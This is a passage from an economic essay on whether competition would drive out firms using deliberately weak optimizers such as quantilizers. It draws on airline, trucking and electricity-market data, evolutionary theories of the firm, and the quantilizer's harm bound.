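Koopmans and Lieshout reached a similar conclusion about airlines in *Airline cost changes* (2016). They judged that most airline markets have a few competitors with somewhat different services. They concluded that an airline passes on less than half of a cost change that it alone faces, but more than half of a change that affects the whole sector. They based this on market concentration data and economic models, which provide weaker evidence than a direct measurement of fares would.

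Many trucking contracts use a formula to separate fuel price changes shared by all carriers from one carrier's cost advantage. The shipper pays a fuel surcharge per mile equal to the national average diesel price minus an agreed base price, divided by an agreed fuel economy, often around 6 miles per gallon. At 6 miles per gallon, a $1 increase in the price of a gallon of diesel raises the surcharge by 16.7 cents a mile. A truck that gets 7.43 miles per gallon, ATRI's average for 2025, spends 13.5 cents a mile more on fuel. Shippers usually pay no surcharge for empty miles, so if one mile in six is empty, the added surcharge averages 13.9 cents over all miles, close to the 13.5-cent increase in cost.

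Suppose a second carrier's software plans speeds and routes slightly worse, so its trucks use 1 percent more fuel. It receives the same surcharge as the first carrier, because the formula uses the national diesel price and an agreed fuel economy, not the carrier's actual fuel use. The surcharge passes the fuel cost shared by all carriers on to the shipper, but the second carrier pays for its extra fuel itself.

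Fabra and Reguant measured pass-through directly in the Spanish wholesale electricity market in *Pass-Through of Emissions Costs in Electricity Markets* (2014). They studied the period around 2005, when the European Union began to require power plants to hold a permit for each ton of carbon dioxide they emit. Electricity prices rose by more than 80 percent of the permit cost on average, and by close to 100 percent in hours of high demand. They attribute this to demand that barely responds to price and to frequent auctions in which firms can easily change their offers. The cost also rose for many competing plants at once.

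The permit rule applied to every plant but cost some more than others, so it can change who is competitive. A coal plant emits more than twice as much carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour as an efficient gas plant, and a nuclear plant emits almost none while running. When a gas plant sets the price, the coal plant recovers less than half of its permit cost, while the nuclear plant gets a higher price without paying for permits.

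### Power schedules with nearly equal costs and very different profits

Electricity markets also show what happens when a whole industry relies on one imperfect optimizer. Market operators can't simply call plants in order of cost, because many plants are expensive to start, cannot run below a minimum output, and have to stay on for several hours. In much of the United States, the operator therefore collects detailed offers the day before and has a computer choose which plants to switch on and when. This is called the unit commitment problem, and it is so hard that operators usually stop the computer before it has proved that a schedule is the cheapest. Optimality gaps of 0.1 or 0.001 percent are common in practice, according to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), a paper from two US national laboratories and the University of Tennessee. The operator ends up with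 one of the nearly optimal schedules by chance, whereas a quantilizer would deliberately choose at random among good plans.

When one company owns all the plants, the choice between schedules with nearly equal total costs hardly matters, because only the total cost counts. Oren, Svoboda and Johnson (1997), in *Volatility of unit commitment in competitive electricity markets*, warned that central scheduling runs into new difficulties when the plants have different owners. Their related study from the same year, *Equity and Efficiency of Unit Commitment in Competitive Electricity Markets*, simulated 17 generating units using load data from Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. The schedules had almost the same total cost, but the units' combined profit varied by up to 6 percent from one schedule to another, as quoted in *Revisiting MIP Gaps and Pricing in RTO-scale Unit Commitment*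 (Eldridge and O'Neill, 2018).

Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren (2008), in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, repeated the exercise with one day of offers from all 276 dispatchable units in New England. They computed the cheapest schedule, which cost $8.07 million, and used an older method to compute 11 others. Those 11 cost 0.5 to 1.8 percent more, so they are a good stand-in for the results of a slightly weak optimizer. In each, 109 to 141 units earned a different amount than in the cheapest schedule. One unit that was off in the cheapest schedule lost up to $13,716 when a worse schedule started it for a short run.

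In Sioshansi and colleagues' figures, the 11 worse schedules raised the cost of generation by about $102,000 on average and payments to generators by about $360,000, so the generators as a group did better under them. One reason is that all 11 schedules raised the price in one evening hour by more than $45 per megawatt-hour, and every unit running in that hour received the higher price. Pass-through of the added cost was therefore about 350 percent on that day. A single day in a simplified model can't establish a general rate, but it shows that customers can pay for an industry's poor planning while the firms on average lose nothing.

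The payments in that comparison include make-whole payments, which operators make to any unit whose revenue for the day does not cover the costs in its offer. These payments partly even out profits. Without them, a unit's profit for the day differed from its profit under the cheapest schedule by an average of $1,261 to $1,806, depending on the schedule. With them, the average difference was $845 to $1,225. The largest differences, up to $33,641, did not shrink, because they were windfalls and make-whole payments only cover losses. Generators can also exploit these payments. *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, by Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, cites the example of JP Morgan, which agreed to a $410 million settlement over its conduct in the Californian market.

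A smaller optimality gap does not reliably make the shifts smaller. Sioshansi and colleagues also solved New England's complete scheduling problem, which includes customers' bids, and recorded 38 intermediate schedules before reaching the best one. A schedule 0.13 percent short of the best changed units' profits by an average of 4 cents per megawatt-hour, while a later schedule only 0.001 percent short changed them by 26 cents.

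Sioshansi and Tignor (2012), in *Do Centrally Committed Electricity Markets Provide Useful Price Signals?*, found that lucky and unlucky days often don't cancel out over a year. They scheduled the New England system day by day with 2005 demand, stopping the computer at a gap of 1 percent, 0.01 percent, 0.0001 percent or zero. They included make-whole payments. Of the 276 units, 105 either never ran or ran identically in all four cases. Among the rest, one unit earned $8.1 million in the year under the cheapest schedules, $13.9 million at a gap of 0.01 percent and $7.3 million at a gap of 1 percent.

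Another unit earned $234,000 less on one September day at the 0.01 percent gap than under the cheapest schedule, although it produced nearly as much power. In one afternoon hour, the price at its location was $60 instead of $502 because the computer had switched on different plants elsewhere. Flexible plants that run mainly at peak times had the most variable profits. Sioshansi and Tignor used the offers from one February day for the whole year, so these figures are illustrations, not the actual earnings of particular plants.

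Much of this instability comes from the pricing rule. Eldridge and colleagues give an example with five identical plants that must each produce either 25 megawatt-hours or nothing, at a cost of $15 per megawatt-hour. Cheaper plants are already running, and the operator needs four of the five. Under the standard rule, the next plant that can produce a little more sets the price, at $25 per megawatt-hour. Each of the four chosen plants makes a $250 profit and the fifth makes none, though it is exactly as efficient as the others. Under an alternative rule, the operator calculates prices as if plants could be partly switched on. The price is then $15 and all five plants make zero profit, so the plant left out loses nothing by it.

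They tested this on 12 cases with 96 generators and four cases with about 1,000 generators, based on the large eastern US market PJM. For each nearly optimal schedule, they added up every gain and loss to generators and consumers relative to the best known schedule. Under the standard rule, the sum averaged 10.1 percent of system cost in the smaller system and 0.80 percent in the larger one. Under a carefully constructed version of the alternative rule, it averaged 0.12 percent and 0.01 percent. A version that treats only the plants already chosen as partly switchable raised the figure to 25.1 percent in the smaller system. In an earlier test by Eldridge and O'Neill, also based on PJM, the average transfer was 4.5 percent of system cost under standard pricing and 0.19 percent under a rule of the alternative kind.

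The alternative rule works because the price does not depend on which good schedule the computer finds. Eldridge and colleagues prove that the reshuffling cannot exceed twice the schedule's optimality gap in dollars plus four times the difference between the schedule's cost and the cost in the pricing calculation. No such limit is known for the standard rule.

A plant owner could reasonably object if the market operator adopted a weaker optimizer, even one that raised total costs by only 0.1 percent, because the owner's profit might change by far more than that. But profit could rise or fall, and better pricing could remove most of the change. No plant would be at a disadvantage for having been more careful than its rivals.

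### A rule that binds every competitor

A rule that requires all competitors to use weak optimizers makes them share a cost that one firm would otherwise bear alone. In the example with ten firms, a 1 percent cost rise takes 4 percent of profit when all of them bear it, compared with 39 percent when only one does. If such a rule made every airline burn 1 percent more fuel in 2026, it would cost the airlines about $3.7 billion. If they recovered 78 percent of that, as they seem to have done with their other cost increases, passengers and shippers would pay about $2.9 billion, or 58 cents per passenger. The airlines would lose $0.8 billion, less than 2 percent of their operating profit. The second premise is therefore false in this case, and the conclusion that weak optimization is untenable does not follow.

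Such a rule works less well if some competitors escape it. Suppose it covers nine of the ten firms and exempts the tenth, which is foreign. Each of the nine loses 9 percent of its profit, about twice as much as if the rule covered all ten, and the exempt firm's profit rises by 43 percent. The nine would probably survive, but they would have a strong reason to lobby against the rule or move operations abroad.

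Airlines already complain about a similar problem with sustainable aviation fuel, which costs more than ordinary jet fuel. It will add $5.8 billion to the industry's fuel bill in 2027, according to Owens Thomsen. That is 1.3 percent of the bill, about what a slightly weak fuel planner might waste. European rules require suppliers to blend some of this fuel into what they sell at the region's airports, and IATA lists such mandates among the burdens that could make European airlines less competitive. An airline that flies passengers from Paris to Bangkok through Dubai buys European fuel only for the first leg, while one that flies nonstop buys it for the whole trip. Domestic trucking and grocery retailing are much less exposed to foreign rivals, because the work has to be done where the customers are.

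Customers can also switch to a substitute that the rule does not cover. After the 22 percent increase in 2026, IATA expects air freight prices to fall by 3 percent in 2027, and The STAT Trade Times reports that being more price-competitive with sea freight should support demand. Price increases make air freight less competitive with sea freight. A rule for truckers would send some freight to railroads unless it also covered the railroads' planning systems.

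Even with no foreign rivals and no substitutes, some customers will buy less when prices rise. In the ten-firm example, output falls by 2 percent when all costs rise by 1 percent, and it would fall less if customers were less sensitive to price. Air travel still grew slightly in 2026, but between June and December IATA lowered its traffic forecast for every region. In Asia Pacific, expected growth fell from 5.1 to 2.3 percent. In North America, where airlines had to raise fares quickly, IATA now expects traffic to shrink by 0.1 percent instead of growing by 0.8 percent. The war's disruptions probably account for some of these reductions, so the effect of higher fares is hard to isolate. Household savings are shrinking and borrowing costs are rising. Owens Thomsen expects softer demand to follow, so airlines may still lose some of the passengers who have so far paid the higher fares.

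## Whether competition removes firms with slightly higher costs

An airline that cannot pass on a cost increase its rivals don't face earns less than they do, but it may keep flying for decades. The argument's third premise is that competition removes the costlier firm or forces it to change its methods. Since 1950, economists have debated how reliably this happens.

### Selection by profit

The American economist Armen Alchian borrowed the idea from biology. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that managers can't maximize profit because they don't know how their decisions will turn out. Firms survive if they make profits and disappear if they make losses, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving,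 and they look wise. If the gas supply moves to another road, different travelers keep going, though nobody has changed course.

Three years later Milton Friedman used a stronger version to defend the assumption that firms maximize profit. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) quotes his argument that a business that behaves like a profit maximizer prospers and expands, while one that doesn't will shrink and survive only if outsiders keep putting money in. Stephen Enke had gone further in 1951, arguing that under active competition only firms at or near their best possible position survive in the long run.

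Alchian's test is much easier for a weak optimizer to pass than Enke's. A firm needs only a positive profit, which it gets by being better than its actual competitors, "even if all the competitors loaf". An airline with a 4 percent margin that adds 1 percent to its costs still makes a profit of about 3 percent, so it passes Alchian's test, though it would fail Enke's if its rivals planned better.

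Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of efficiency, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. In the example, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is back to even. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and in each of them one player has been ahead the whole time by luck alone. A trucking company that has lasted a century may be very well run, or it may be one of the few lucky survivors among many that started.

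### Where the theory holds and where it fails

Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, turned the verbal argument into a model in which firms pay for growth out of their own profits. Prices are fixed and all firms can use the same technology. The most profitable firms grow fastest, so in the long run they make up almost the whole industry.

Blume and Easley let prices change as firms grow. In their model, each firm has one owner, who cannot borrow and decides every period how much revenue to spend and how much to reinvest. They prove that between two equally patient owners, the one whose firm consistently earns the higher return drives the other out. But patience can make up for a lower return, because the owner's discount factor (how much a dollar next year is worth to the owner today) counts as much as the return. Suppose one owner values next year's dollar at 95 cents and earns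 5 percent, while another values it at 96 cents and earns 4 percent. Multiplying each discount factor by one plus the return gives 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975 for the first owner and 0.96 × 1.04 = 0.9984 for the second. If those numbers held every year, the second firm would take over the market despite its lower return, because its owner reinvests more.

When the firms with the best method expand, their extra output lowers prices, and another method may become more profitable at the new prices. If prices respond strongly enough, the industry can cycle forever without settling into an efficient state. In their later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), Blume and Easley add that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones in the process.

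Blume and Easley find that outside investors can be relied on to refuse money to badly run firms only if all of them judge the firms correctly. In that case the bad firms never open, so competition has none to remove. Investors who are too optimistic can keep an unprofitable firm alive indefinitely, and in some of the examples these investors' wealth grows.

The 2007 survey also describes Dutta and Radner's result for firms with uncertain profits. A firm run purely to maximize the expected value of its dividends pays out any cash above a certain level. Because its reserve is limited, a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. The policy with the best chance of survival keeps more cash than the dividend-maximizing policy does.

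### How long selection takes

None of these theorems gives a deadline. Winter's simple case, with fixed prices and reinvested profits, allows a rough estimate. If a firm has operating margin m and sells T dollars' worth of goods a year for each dollar of capital, it grows by T × m a year. For two firms, A and B, that start at the same size:

**size of A relative to B after t years = [(1 + T × m of A) / (1 + T × m of B)]^t**

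Suppose firm A has a 2 percent margin and firm B has 1 percent. If yearly sales equal capital, A grows by 2 percent a year and B by 1 percent, and A needs 70 years to become twice as large as B. If yearly sales are four times capital, as in some retail and transport businesses, the growth rates are 8 and 4 percent and A needs 18 years.

The table applies the formula to the airlines and the grocer from the discussion of margins. For every $100 of sales, the airlines have about $96 of capital and the grocer has $20. The airlines' margin is 4.1 percent and the grocer's is 2.1 percent. Logistics makes up 5 percent of the grocer's costs.

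| Disadvantage | Margin gap (percentage points) | Years until an efficient rival is twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, all costs 1% higher | 0.96 | 72 |
| Airline, 1% more fuel | 0.30 | 230 |
| Grocer, all costs 1% higher | 0.98 | 15 |
| Grocer, deliveries 1% costlier | 0.05 | 310 |

An airline whose flight planner wastes 1 percent of its fuel would take about 230 years to fall to half its rival's size. That is too distant to be a literal forecast, but it shows how weak this form of selection is. The grocer would take only fifteen years, and a supermarket chain's owners would notice the trend well before then.

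Debt speeds up selection. If lenders supply half of each firm's capital, a given difference in profit is twice as large relative to the shareholders' half, and the times in the table fall by roughly half. Dividends slow selection because money paid to shareholders doesn't finance growth.

Falling prices could be more dangerous to the costlier firm. Suppose prices fall until the efficient firm breaks even after interest. A rival with 1 percent higher costs would then lose about $1 a year for every $100 of annual sales. If shareholders own half of an airline's $96 of capital, these losses would take 48 years to use up their $48. The grocer's shareholders have $10, which would last ten years. An airline that has already lost most of its shareholders' money and has $5 left would last five.

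Whether a firm with slightly higher costs survives also depends on which of the earlier models of competition applies. In Cournot's model with ten firms and a 4 percent margin, a firm with 1 percent higher costs loses 39 percent of its profit but stays in the market indefinitely. It stops producing only when its costs are about 4.6 percent above its rivals'. Where each sale goes to the lowest bid, as in wholesale electricity, a slightly cheaper rival with spare capacity can take the firm's sales within the hour.

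### Inefficient firms that stay in business

Firms in the same industry don't have nearly equal costs, as they would if competition quickly removed those with slightly higher costs. Harvey Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, collected cases in which consultants had rearranged work in factories and raised output per worker by tens of percent, without new machines. He called the wasted potential X-inefficiency and thought firms tolerate it because managers and workers don't push themselves as hard as they could unless someone makes them.

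Later economists had records on thousands of individual plants. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The rankings also persist from year to year. Some of the gap is surely measurement error, because statisticians usually measure output in dollars and cannot see every difference in quality or equipment. But even if nine tenths of it were error, a gap of about 9 percent would remain.

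In these records, less productive plants are more likely to close, and tougher competition removes more of the worst ones. Syverson showed this for ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too soon to travel far, so each city is nearly a separate market. In cities with many producers close together, customers can easily switch, and even the least productive plants are more productive than their counterparts elsewhere. This kind of competition removes plants at the bottom of the range, and a plant that is 1 percent less productive than the best is far above that level.

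The strongest evidence for the third premise comes from retailing. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan studied American stores in the 1990s and found that nearly all growth in sales per worker came from new stores replacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new stores belonged to national chains, and many of those that closed were independent. A grocer therefore can't assume that its market will tolerate inefficiency. But those chains had a large advantage over the stores they displaced and could copy a successful store across the country, so the study doesn't show that a chain with a slightly worse delivery planner loses to another chain.

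Even some power producers have survived while earning much less than they could. *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Multi-Unit Auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) compared the offers that generators made in the Texas spot market with the most profitable offers they could have made, given their costs and their rivals' behavior. Large sellers came close to the best offers. Small sellers raised their asking price too steeply for additional power and so missed profitable sales. Hortaçsu and Puller suggest that a small seller gains too little from better bidding to justify the effort. The mistakes did not threaten these firms' survival, because they reduced revenue instead of raising costs and because most Texan power at the time was sold under contracts outside this market. A weak optimizer that controls a small part of a firm's costs would be in a similar position.

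### Truckers with different costs

ATRI's 2026 report shows cost differences between truckload fleets that are larger than their average profit, although very thin margins should make such differences especially hard to sustain. Average spending on buying and leasing trucks differed by 5.1 cents a mile in 2025 across size groups, from fleets with five trucks to those with more than 1,000. A carrier with average costs and a 1 percent margin earns 2.4 cents a mile. ATRI calls the 5.1-cent difference unusually small, because mid-sized fleets normally pay noticeably more than large fleets, which get volume discounts, and small fleets, which buy used trucks.

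Fleets recover part of such a disadvantage in other costs. Truckload fleets with fewer than five trucks save on equipment but have the highest repair costs. Fleets with more than 1,000 trucks pay 3.1 cents a mile less in insurance premiums than fleets with 26 to 100 trucks, but they also spend 5.4 cents a mile on claims they cover themselves and 3.6 cents on litigation. ATRI found an even wider range among specialized carriers, such as those with tank or flatbed trailers. Those with 26 to 100 trucks spent 33.2 cents a mile on trucks, while those with fewer than 26 spent less than 13 cents. These are group averages for single items, so total costs probably differ less. Even so, the differences make it hard to believe that shippers and lenders force out every carrier whose costs are 1 percent, or 2.3 cents a mile, too high.

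In 2024, during the freight recession, the average truckload carrier had an operating margin of minus 2.3 percent (Lockridge, 2025, *Fleet Margins Fall as Trucking Costs Set New Records in ATRI's 2025 Report*). At that year's average cost and mileage, this was a loss of about $4,200 per truck. Bankruptcies rose, but the carriers that reported to ATRI in both years cut their fleets by an average of only 2.2 percent. Overdrive reports that carriers cut another 2.4 percent in 2025, the largest reduction since the recession began in 2022. These averages leave out carriers that closed, so they understate the damage. Even so, many firms survived a loss more than twice as large as the effect of a 1 percent cost disadvantage.

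The carriers that left the industry were mostly very small. Each month since late 2022, more carriers had lost their operating licenses than had received new ones, but Lockridge notes that owner-operators and tiny fleets account for most of those numbers. ATRI's figures suggest that such businesses spend less on trucks than mid-sized fleets do. They generally have less cash and depend more on the spot market, where the price per mile changes by far more than carriers' costs differ. U.S. Bank recorded a 44-cent rise in that price between May 2025 and February 2026, more than eight times the 5.1-cent gap in costs. A carrier that relied on spot loads therefore benefited more from having enough cash to last until February than from having the lowest costs in May.

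A firm's failure can also lower its rivals' costs. Yellow, one of the largest less-than-truckload carriers, closed in 2023, deep in debt and in a dispute with its union. Thousands of its trucks went to auction at a discount. ATRI gives this as one reason the remaining less-than-truckload carriers' equipment costs fell from 39.4 cents a mile in 2023 to 35.5 cents in 2024. The survivors' costs fell partly because Yellow had failed, whereas the selection argument assumes that a firm fails because its rivals already have lower costs.

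### Cheap airlines that lose to expensive ones

A small cost advantage does not always decide competition between airlines. In IATA's forecast for North America, network carriers, which run large hubs and sell business class and connecting flights, appear better placed in 2026 than low-cost carriers, despite having higher costs per seat. Low-cost carriers depend more on domestic travelers and typically have few premium seats with which to recover higher fuel costs.

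The low-cost carriers Spirit and Frontier still have lower costs than the older American network airlines. Visual Approach, which publishes data on the airline industry, compared the cost of flying one seat one mile in the third quarters of 2019 and 2025. The cost rose by about three cents at the network airlines and about two cents at Spirit and Frontier, so the low-cost carriers' advantage on a 1,000-mile flight grew by about $10 a seat. By comparison, one percent of all costs is $2.19 per passenger in IATA's June forecast for the world's airlines.

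They lost on revenue instead. *Spirit Airlines apologizes to all the Americans who can't afford any summer vacation flights* (Yamat, 2026) describes how American, Delta and United now sell a few basic seats at Spirit's prices while charging other passengers on the same plane much more. They also earn money from loyalty schemes and corporate contracts. Shye Gilad, a former airline captain who teaches at Georgetown University, thinks this flexible pricing has taken away one of the low-cost carriers' few remaining built-in advantages. The large airlines' better price optimization may therefore have hurt Spirit far more than any difference in fuel planning. This supports the case against weak optimization in pricing, where a good system can take a rival's best customers.

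Skift's *America's Low-Cost Airline Playbook Is Broken* reports that the same low-cost model earns consistently positive and often double-digit margins in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. It attributes the weaker American results partly to too many seats on domestic leisure routes. An airline's market and product can evidently affect its margins more than a cost difference of several percent.

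Network airlines' operating margins also differ widely. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Delta's was 10.1 percent, United's 8.9 percent and American's 3.5 percent, according to the *Industry Scorecard* from SWAPA, the Southwest pilots' union. Delta and American each had revenue of around $14 billion. If the gap of 6.6 points lasted and both reinvested all their profit, Delta would be twice American's size in about 11 years. These figures cover only one quarter, but American was still operating with a margin disadvantage almost seven times the one point in the slogan.

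### Investors who accept too little

Friedman allowed for firms that survive on outside money, and airlines as a group seem to do so. In June, IATA forecast that they would earn 4.3 percent on their capital, down from 6.6 percent in 2025, while that capital costs 8.5 percent. IATA says their returns fall short even in the best of times. On about $1.1 trillion of capital, the 4.2-point shortfall is about $47 billion a year, ignoring tax, or 13 times what the industry would save by using 1 percent less fuel.

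If Alchian's positive profit means what remains after investors have received their required return, the average airline fails his test every year. Most airlines survive anyway. Some have government shareholders that value the air connections or having a national airline. Private investors may expect to do better than the average, as the optimists in Blume and Easley's examples do. An aircraft can also fly for 25 years. Once an airline has bought one, flying it makes sense as long as fares cover the running costs, even if buying it was a mistake.

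In the United States, bankruptcy law also lets an airline keep flying while a court reduces its debts. United, Delta and American all did this between 2002 and 2013 and came out with lower wages and less debt. Competition forced them to change their methods, as the third premise allows, but only after they had lost billions of dollars. A lender that takes control of a failing airline may well demand a harder optimizer, and installing a new planning system is far easier than starting a new airline. But the lender would probably look first at wages, aircraft leases and unprofitable routes, where the savings are larger.

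### The airline failures of 2025 and 2026

Spirit Airlines stopped flying on May 2, 2026. It had struggled for years and filed for bankruptcy twice since 2024, as Rose (2026) reports in *Spirit Airlines ceases operations after escalating financial struggles*. In March it agreed on a restructuring plan with its bondholders, but jet fuel prices then soared. Spirit Airlines (2026) blamed the closure on oil prices, other pressures and a lack of additional funding. Its extra fuel costs in March and April came to nearly $100 million, according to a court filing reported by ch-aviation. A $500 million federal rescue fell through after existing creditors objected to the terms, Octus reports.

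The savings from a better flight planner would not have covered that bill. If Spirit's fuel price rose by 70 percent, the average increase IATA expected for the year, its fuel for the two months cost about $240 million, and using 1 percent less would have saved about $2.4 million.

Frontier is the best available comparison for Spirit, because it has the most similar business model and it survived. Visual Approach's figures imply that Spirit's cost per seat-mile was about 6.5 percent higher than Frontier's in the third quarter of 2025, so the airline with higher costs did fail. But 6.5 percent is a large gap, and Spirit's troubles probably caused some of it, because Spirit had been cutting flights, which spreads fixed costs over fewer seats. Analysts also told Yamat that Frontier entered the fuel crisis with more cash.

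Frontier had overlapped with Spirit on about 30 percent of its routes and expected 3 to 5 percent more revenue per seat-mile after Spirit closed, according to Axios' *Frontier Airlines facing the same pressures that destroyed budget rival Spirit Airlines* (2026). That increase is worth several times as much as a 1 percent cost saving. So when two weak airlines compete for the same passengers, even a small advantage is very valuable if it determines which of them fails first.

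Norse Atlantic, a low-cost airline that flew long-haul routes from Europe, had other problems besides fuel. Airways' *Norse, Spirit and the Airline Fuel Crunch* reports that it lost $27.3 million from operations in the second quarter of 2026, after a $4.4 million profit a year earlier, even though revenue per unit of flying had risen in its own network. Its aircraft flew less than planned, and disruptions cut production. It arranged $52 million of secured financing in August, but by November 27 it had failed to find enough short-term money, and its Norwegian operating company went bankrupt. Jet fuel prices in Europe were falling by then, but Airways points out that cheaper fuel improves the results of future flights and doesn't pay the debts from months of losses.

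The Star's *Fuel crisis hits three airlines as budget carriers struggle* (2026) reports that the Latvian carrier airBaltic entered bankruptcy protection in the same crisis. The Icelandic low-cost airline Play closed in September 2025, well before the war, and blamed weak ticket sales, bad press and discontent over its change of strategy. None of these airlines attributed its failure to costs slightly above a rival's. The size of the losses supports their explanations, although failing companies do prefer to blame events outside their control.

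### Small gaps and sudden shocks

Competition can still remove an airline with a small disadvantage sooner than the 72 or 230 years in the table, because the disadvantage reduces the cash the airline needs in a crisis. Suppose two airlines each have revenue of $10 billion and operating costs of $9.6 billion. One plans as well as possible, saves its profits and enters a fuel crisis with $1 billion in cash. It loses $500 million a year during the crisis, so it can last 24 months without new money.

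The other airline has had 1 percent higher costs for the past five years. This adds $96 million a year, so it has saved $480 million less and has only $520 million. It loses $596 million a year in the crisis, so its cash lasts 10 months. If the crisis ends after 18 months, the first airline survives and the second doesn't.

If the second airline had wasted only 1 percent of its fuel, its disadvantage would have been about $30 million a year. It would have entered the crisis with $850 million and lasted 19 months, just long enough to survive.

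The example assumes that the efficient airline keeps every dollar it saves. Dutta and Radner's result suggests that an airline run for its shareholders would pay out much of the savings as dividends, so both airlines would enter the crisis with similar reserves. With $1 billion each, the airline with 1 percent higher costs would last 20 months, compared with 24 for the efficient one, and both would survive. An airline that wanted to use a weak optimizer could protect itself by paying smaller dividends in good years.

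## What deliberately weak optimization costs

The example of the two airlines in the fuel crisis assumed a 1 percent difference in costs. The argument's fourth premise is that weak optimization would create a difference of that size. Nobody seems to have measured this for an airline, a trucking company or a grocer. But the mathematics of one design, the quantilizer, shows what the loss in performance depends on, and experiments with robots and software give some idea of how much of that loss occurs in practice.

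### How a quantilizer chooses

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It needs a base distribution (a trusted source of plans), an estimate of what each plan would cost, and a fraction q. If the trusted source is an airline's human dispatchers, the system in principle lists every plan they might produce, with its probability, and sorts the list from cheapest to most expensive. Starting with the cheapest, it keeps plans until their probabilities add up to q. Then it picks one of those plans at random, favoring the ones that dispatchers choose more often.

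With q = 0.1, the system picks at random from the cheapest tenth of the dispatchers' plans. With q = 1 it imitates the dispatchers, and as q approaches zero it picks the cheapest plan they would ever produce.

Let D(a) be the probability that the dispatchers choose plan a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The kept plans have a total probability of q, so the system divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. All other plans get zero. (If a plan straddles the cutoff, only part of its probability counts.) For every plan, therefore:

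**Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q**

Suppose each plan also does some hidden harm h(a) ≥ 0 that the cost estimate misses. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × h(a) over all plans, which is at most 1/q times the dispatchers' expected harm, the sum of D(a) × h(a). So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the dispatchers, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains.

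This works even if nobody knows what the harm is. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the dispatchers' plans has a rest period that satisfies the rules but leaves the pilots exhausted. If exhausting plans are no cheaper than others, the quantilizer picks one 1 in 10,000 times. If they are all among the cheapest 1 percent, which is plausible because rest costs money, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks an exhausting plan 1 in 100 times. A hard optimizer always picks the cheapest plan, so if that plan is exhausting, every crew is exhausted.

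Taylor also proved that no other method gets better expected results under the same limit. No plan may be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the dispatchers, and a quantilizer minimizes expected cost by giving the cheapest plans as much probability as that limit allows. The quantilizer's optimality gap is therefore the smallest a firm can have with this particular guarantee, though a different kind of guarantee might allow a smaller one.

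The proof assumes that hidden effects are only harmful. If ordinary plans also did a lot of hidden good, a quantilizer might keep the harm and lose the good. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that the guarantee still holds if the hidden good has an upper limit. If hidden good and harm are both unlimited, only pure imitation has a guarantee. In flight planning, the hidden good probably has a limit, since a crew schedule can contribute to a crash but is unlikely to produce a large benefit that the airline didn't count.

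### Satisficers and solvers that stop early

A satisficer with a threshold of $95,000 accepts any plan that costs no more than that. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word in the 1950s for how people decide when finding the best option is too hard. A satisficer's owner knows the most a plan will cost, but the threshold doesn't otherwise limit which plan the satisficer picks. MIRI's extreme example is a satisficer that builds a maximizer, since maximizing is a very effective way to meet a threshold. A quantilizer would build one only if the trusted source sometimes did too.

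Commercial planning software commonly stops before it has found the best plan. Electricity market operators' software, for example, accepts a plan once it can prove that the cost is within 0.1 percent of the lowest possible. Stopping early in this way is not a safety measure, because the solver still searches for savings across all permitted plans, including ones no human would make. If a loophole in the rules cuts costs by 3 percent, a solver with a 0.1 percent tolerance has to use it, because any plan without it would be too expensive to accept.

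So we can't infer much about the cost of quantilizing from the low cost of stopping early. A firm could set its solver to a 1 percent tolerance and say that it optimizes weakly, yet get no protection from plans with hidden harm.

### An example with dispatchers

Suppose the dispatchers' plans cost 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The cheapest possible plan costs 93. The average of the cheapest fraction q of a normal distribution is:

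**average cost = 100 − 2 × φ(z) / q**

Here z is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction q of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. For q = 0.1 the height is 0.1755, so the average cost is 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. The table also accounts for the minimum plan cost of 93, which makes a small difference.

| q | Average cost | Optimality gap | Maximum expected harm, compared with dispatchers |
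|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 100.00 | 7.5% | 1 times |
| 0.5 | 98.41 | 5.8% | 2 times |
| 0.1 | 96.50 | 3.8% | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 94.74 | 1.9% | 100 times |
| 0.002 | 93.87 | 0.9% | 500 times |

The airline gets half of the possible saving at q = 0.1. Lowering q to 0.01 saves another 1.8 points but raises the limit on harm from 10 to 100 times the dispatchers' level. To get the gap below 1 percent, the airline has to accept a limit of about 500 times that level.

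How alarming a factor of 500 is depends on how much harm the dispatchers' own plans do. Suppose a plan costs about $1 million and the hidden harm in a dispatcher's plan averages $200. Moving from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 then saves $17,600 per plan but raises the maximum expected harm from $2,000 to $20,000, for a net loss of $400 in the worst case. The sum of cost and maximum expected harm is lowest at a q of about 0.03. If the hidden harm averaged only $2, expected harm would be at most $1,000 even at q = 0.002, and the airline could get within 1 percent of the best plan with little risk.

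The fourth premise is about a firm's total costs. If the table described only an airline's fuel planning, and fuel made up 31.4 percent of the airline's costs, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would raise total costs by 1.2 percent compared with perfect planning. With q = 0.01, the increase would be 0.6 percent. On these invented numbers, the premise holds at the more cautious setting, q = 0.1, but not at q = 0.01.

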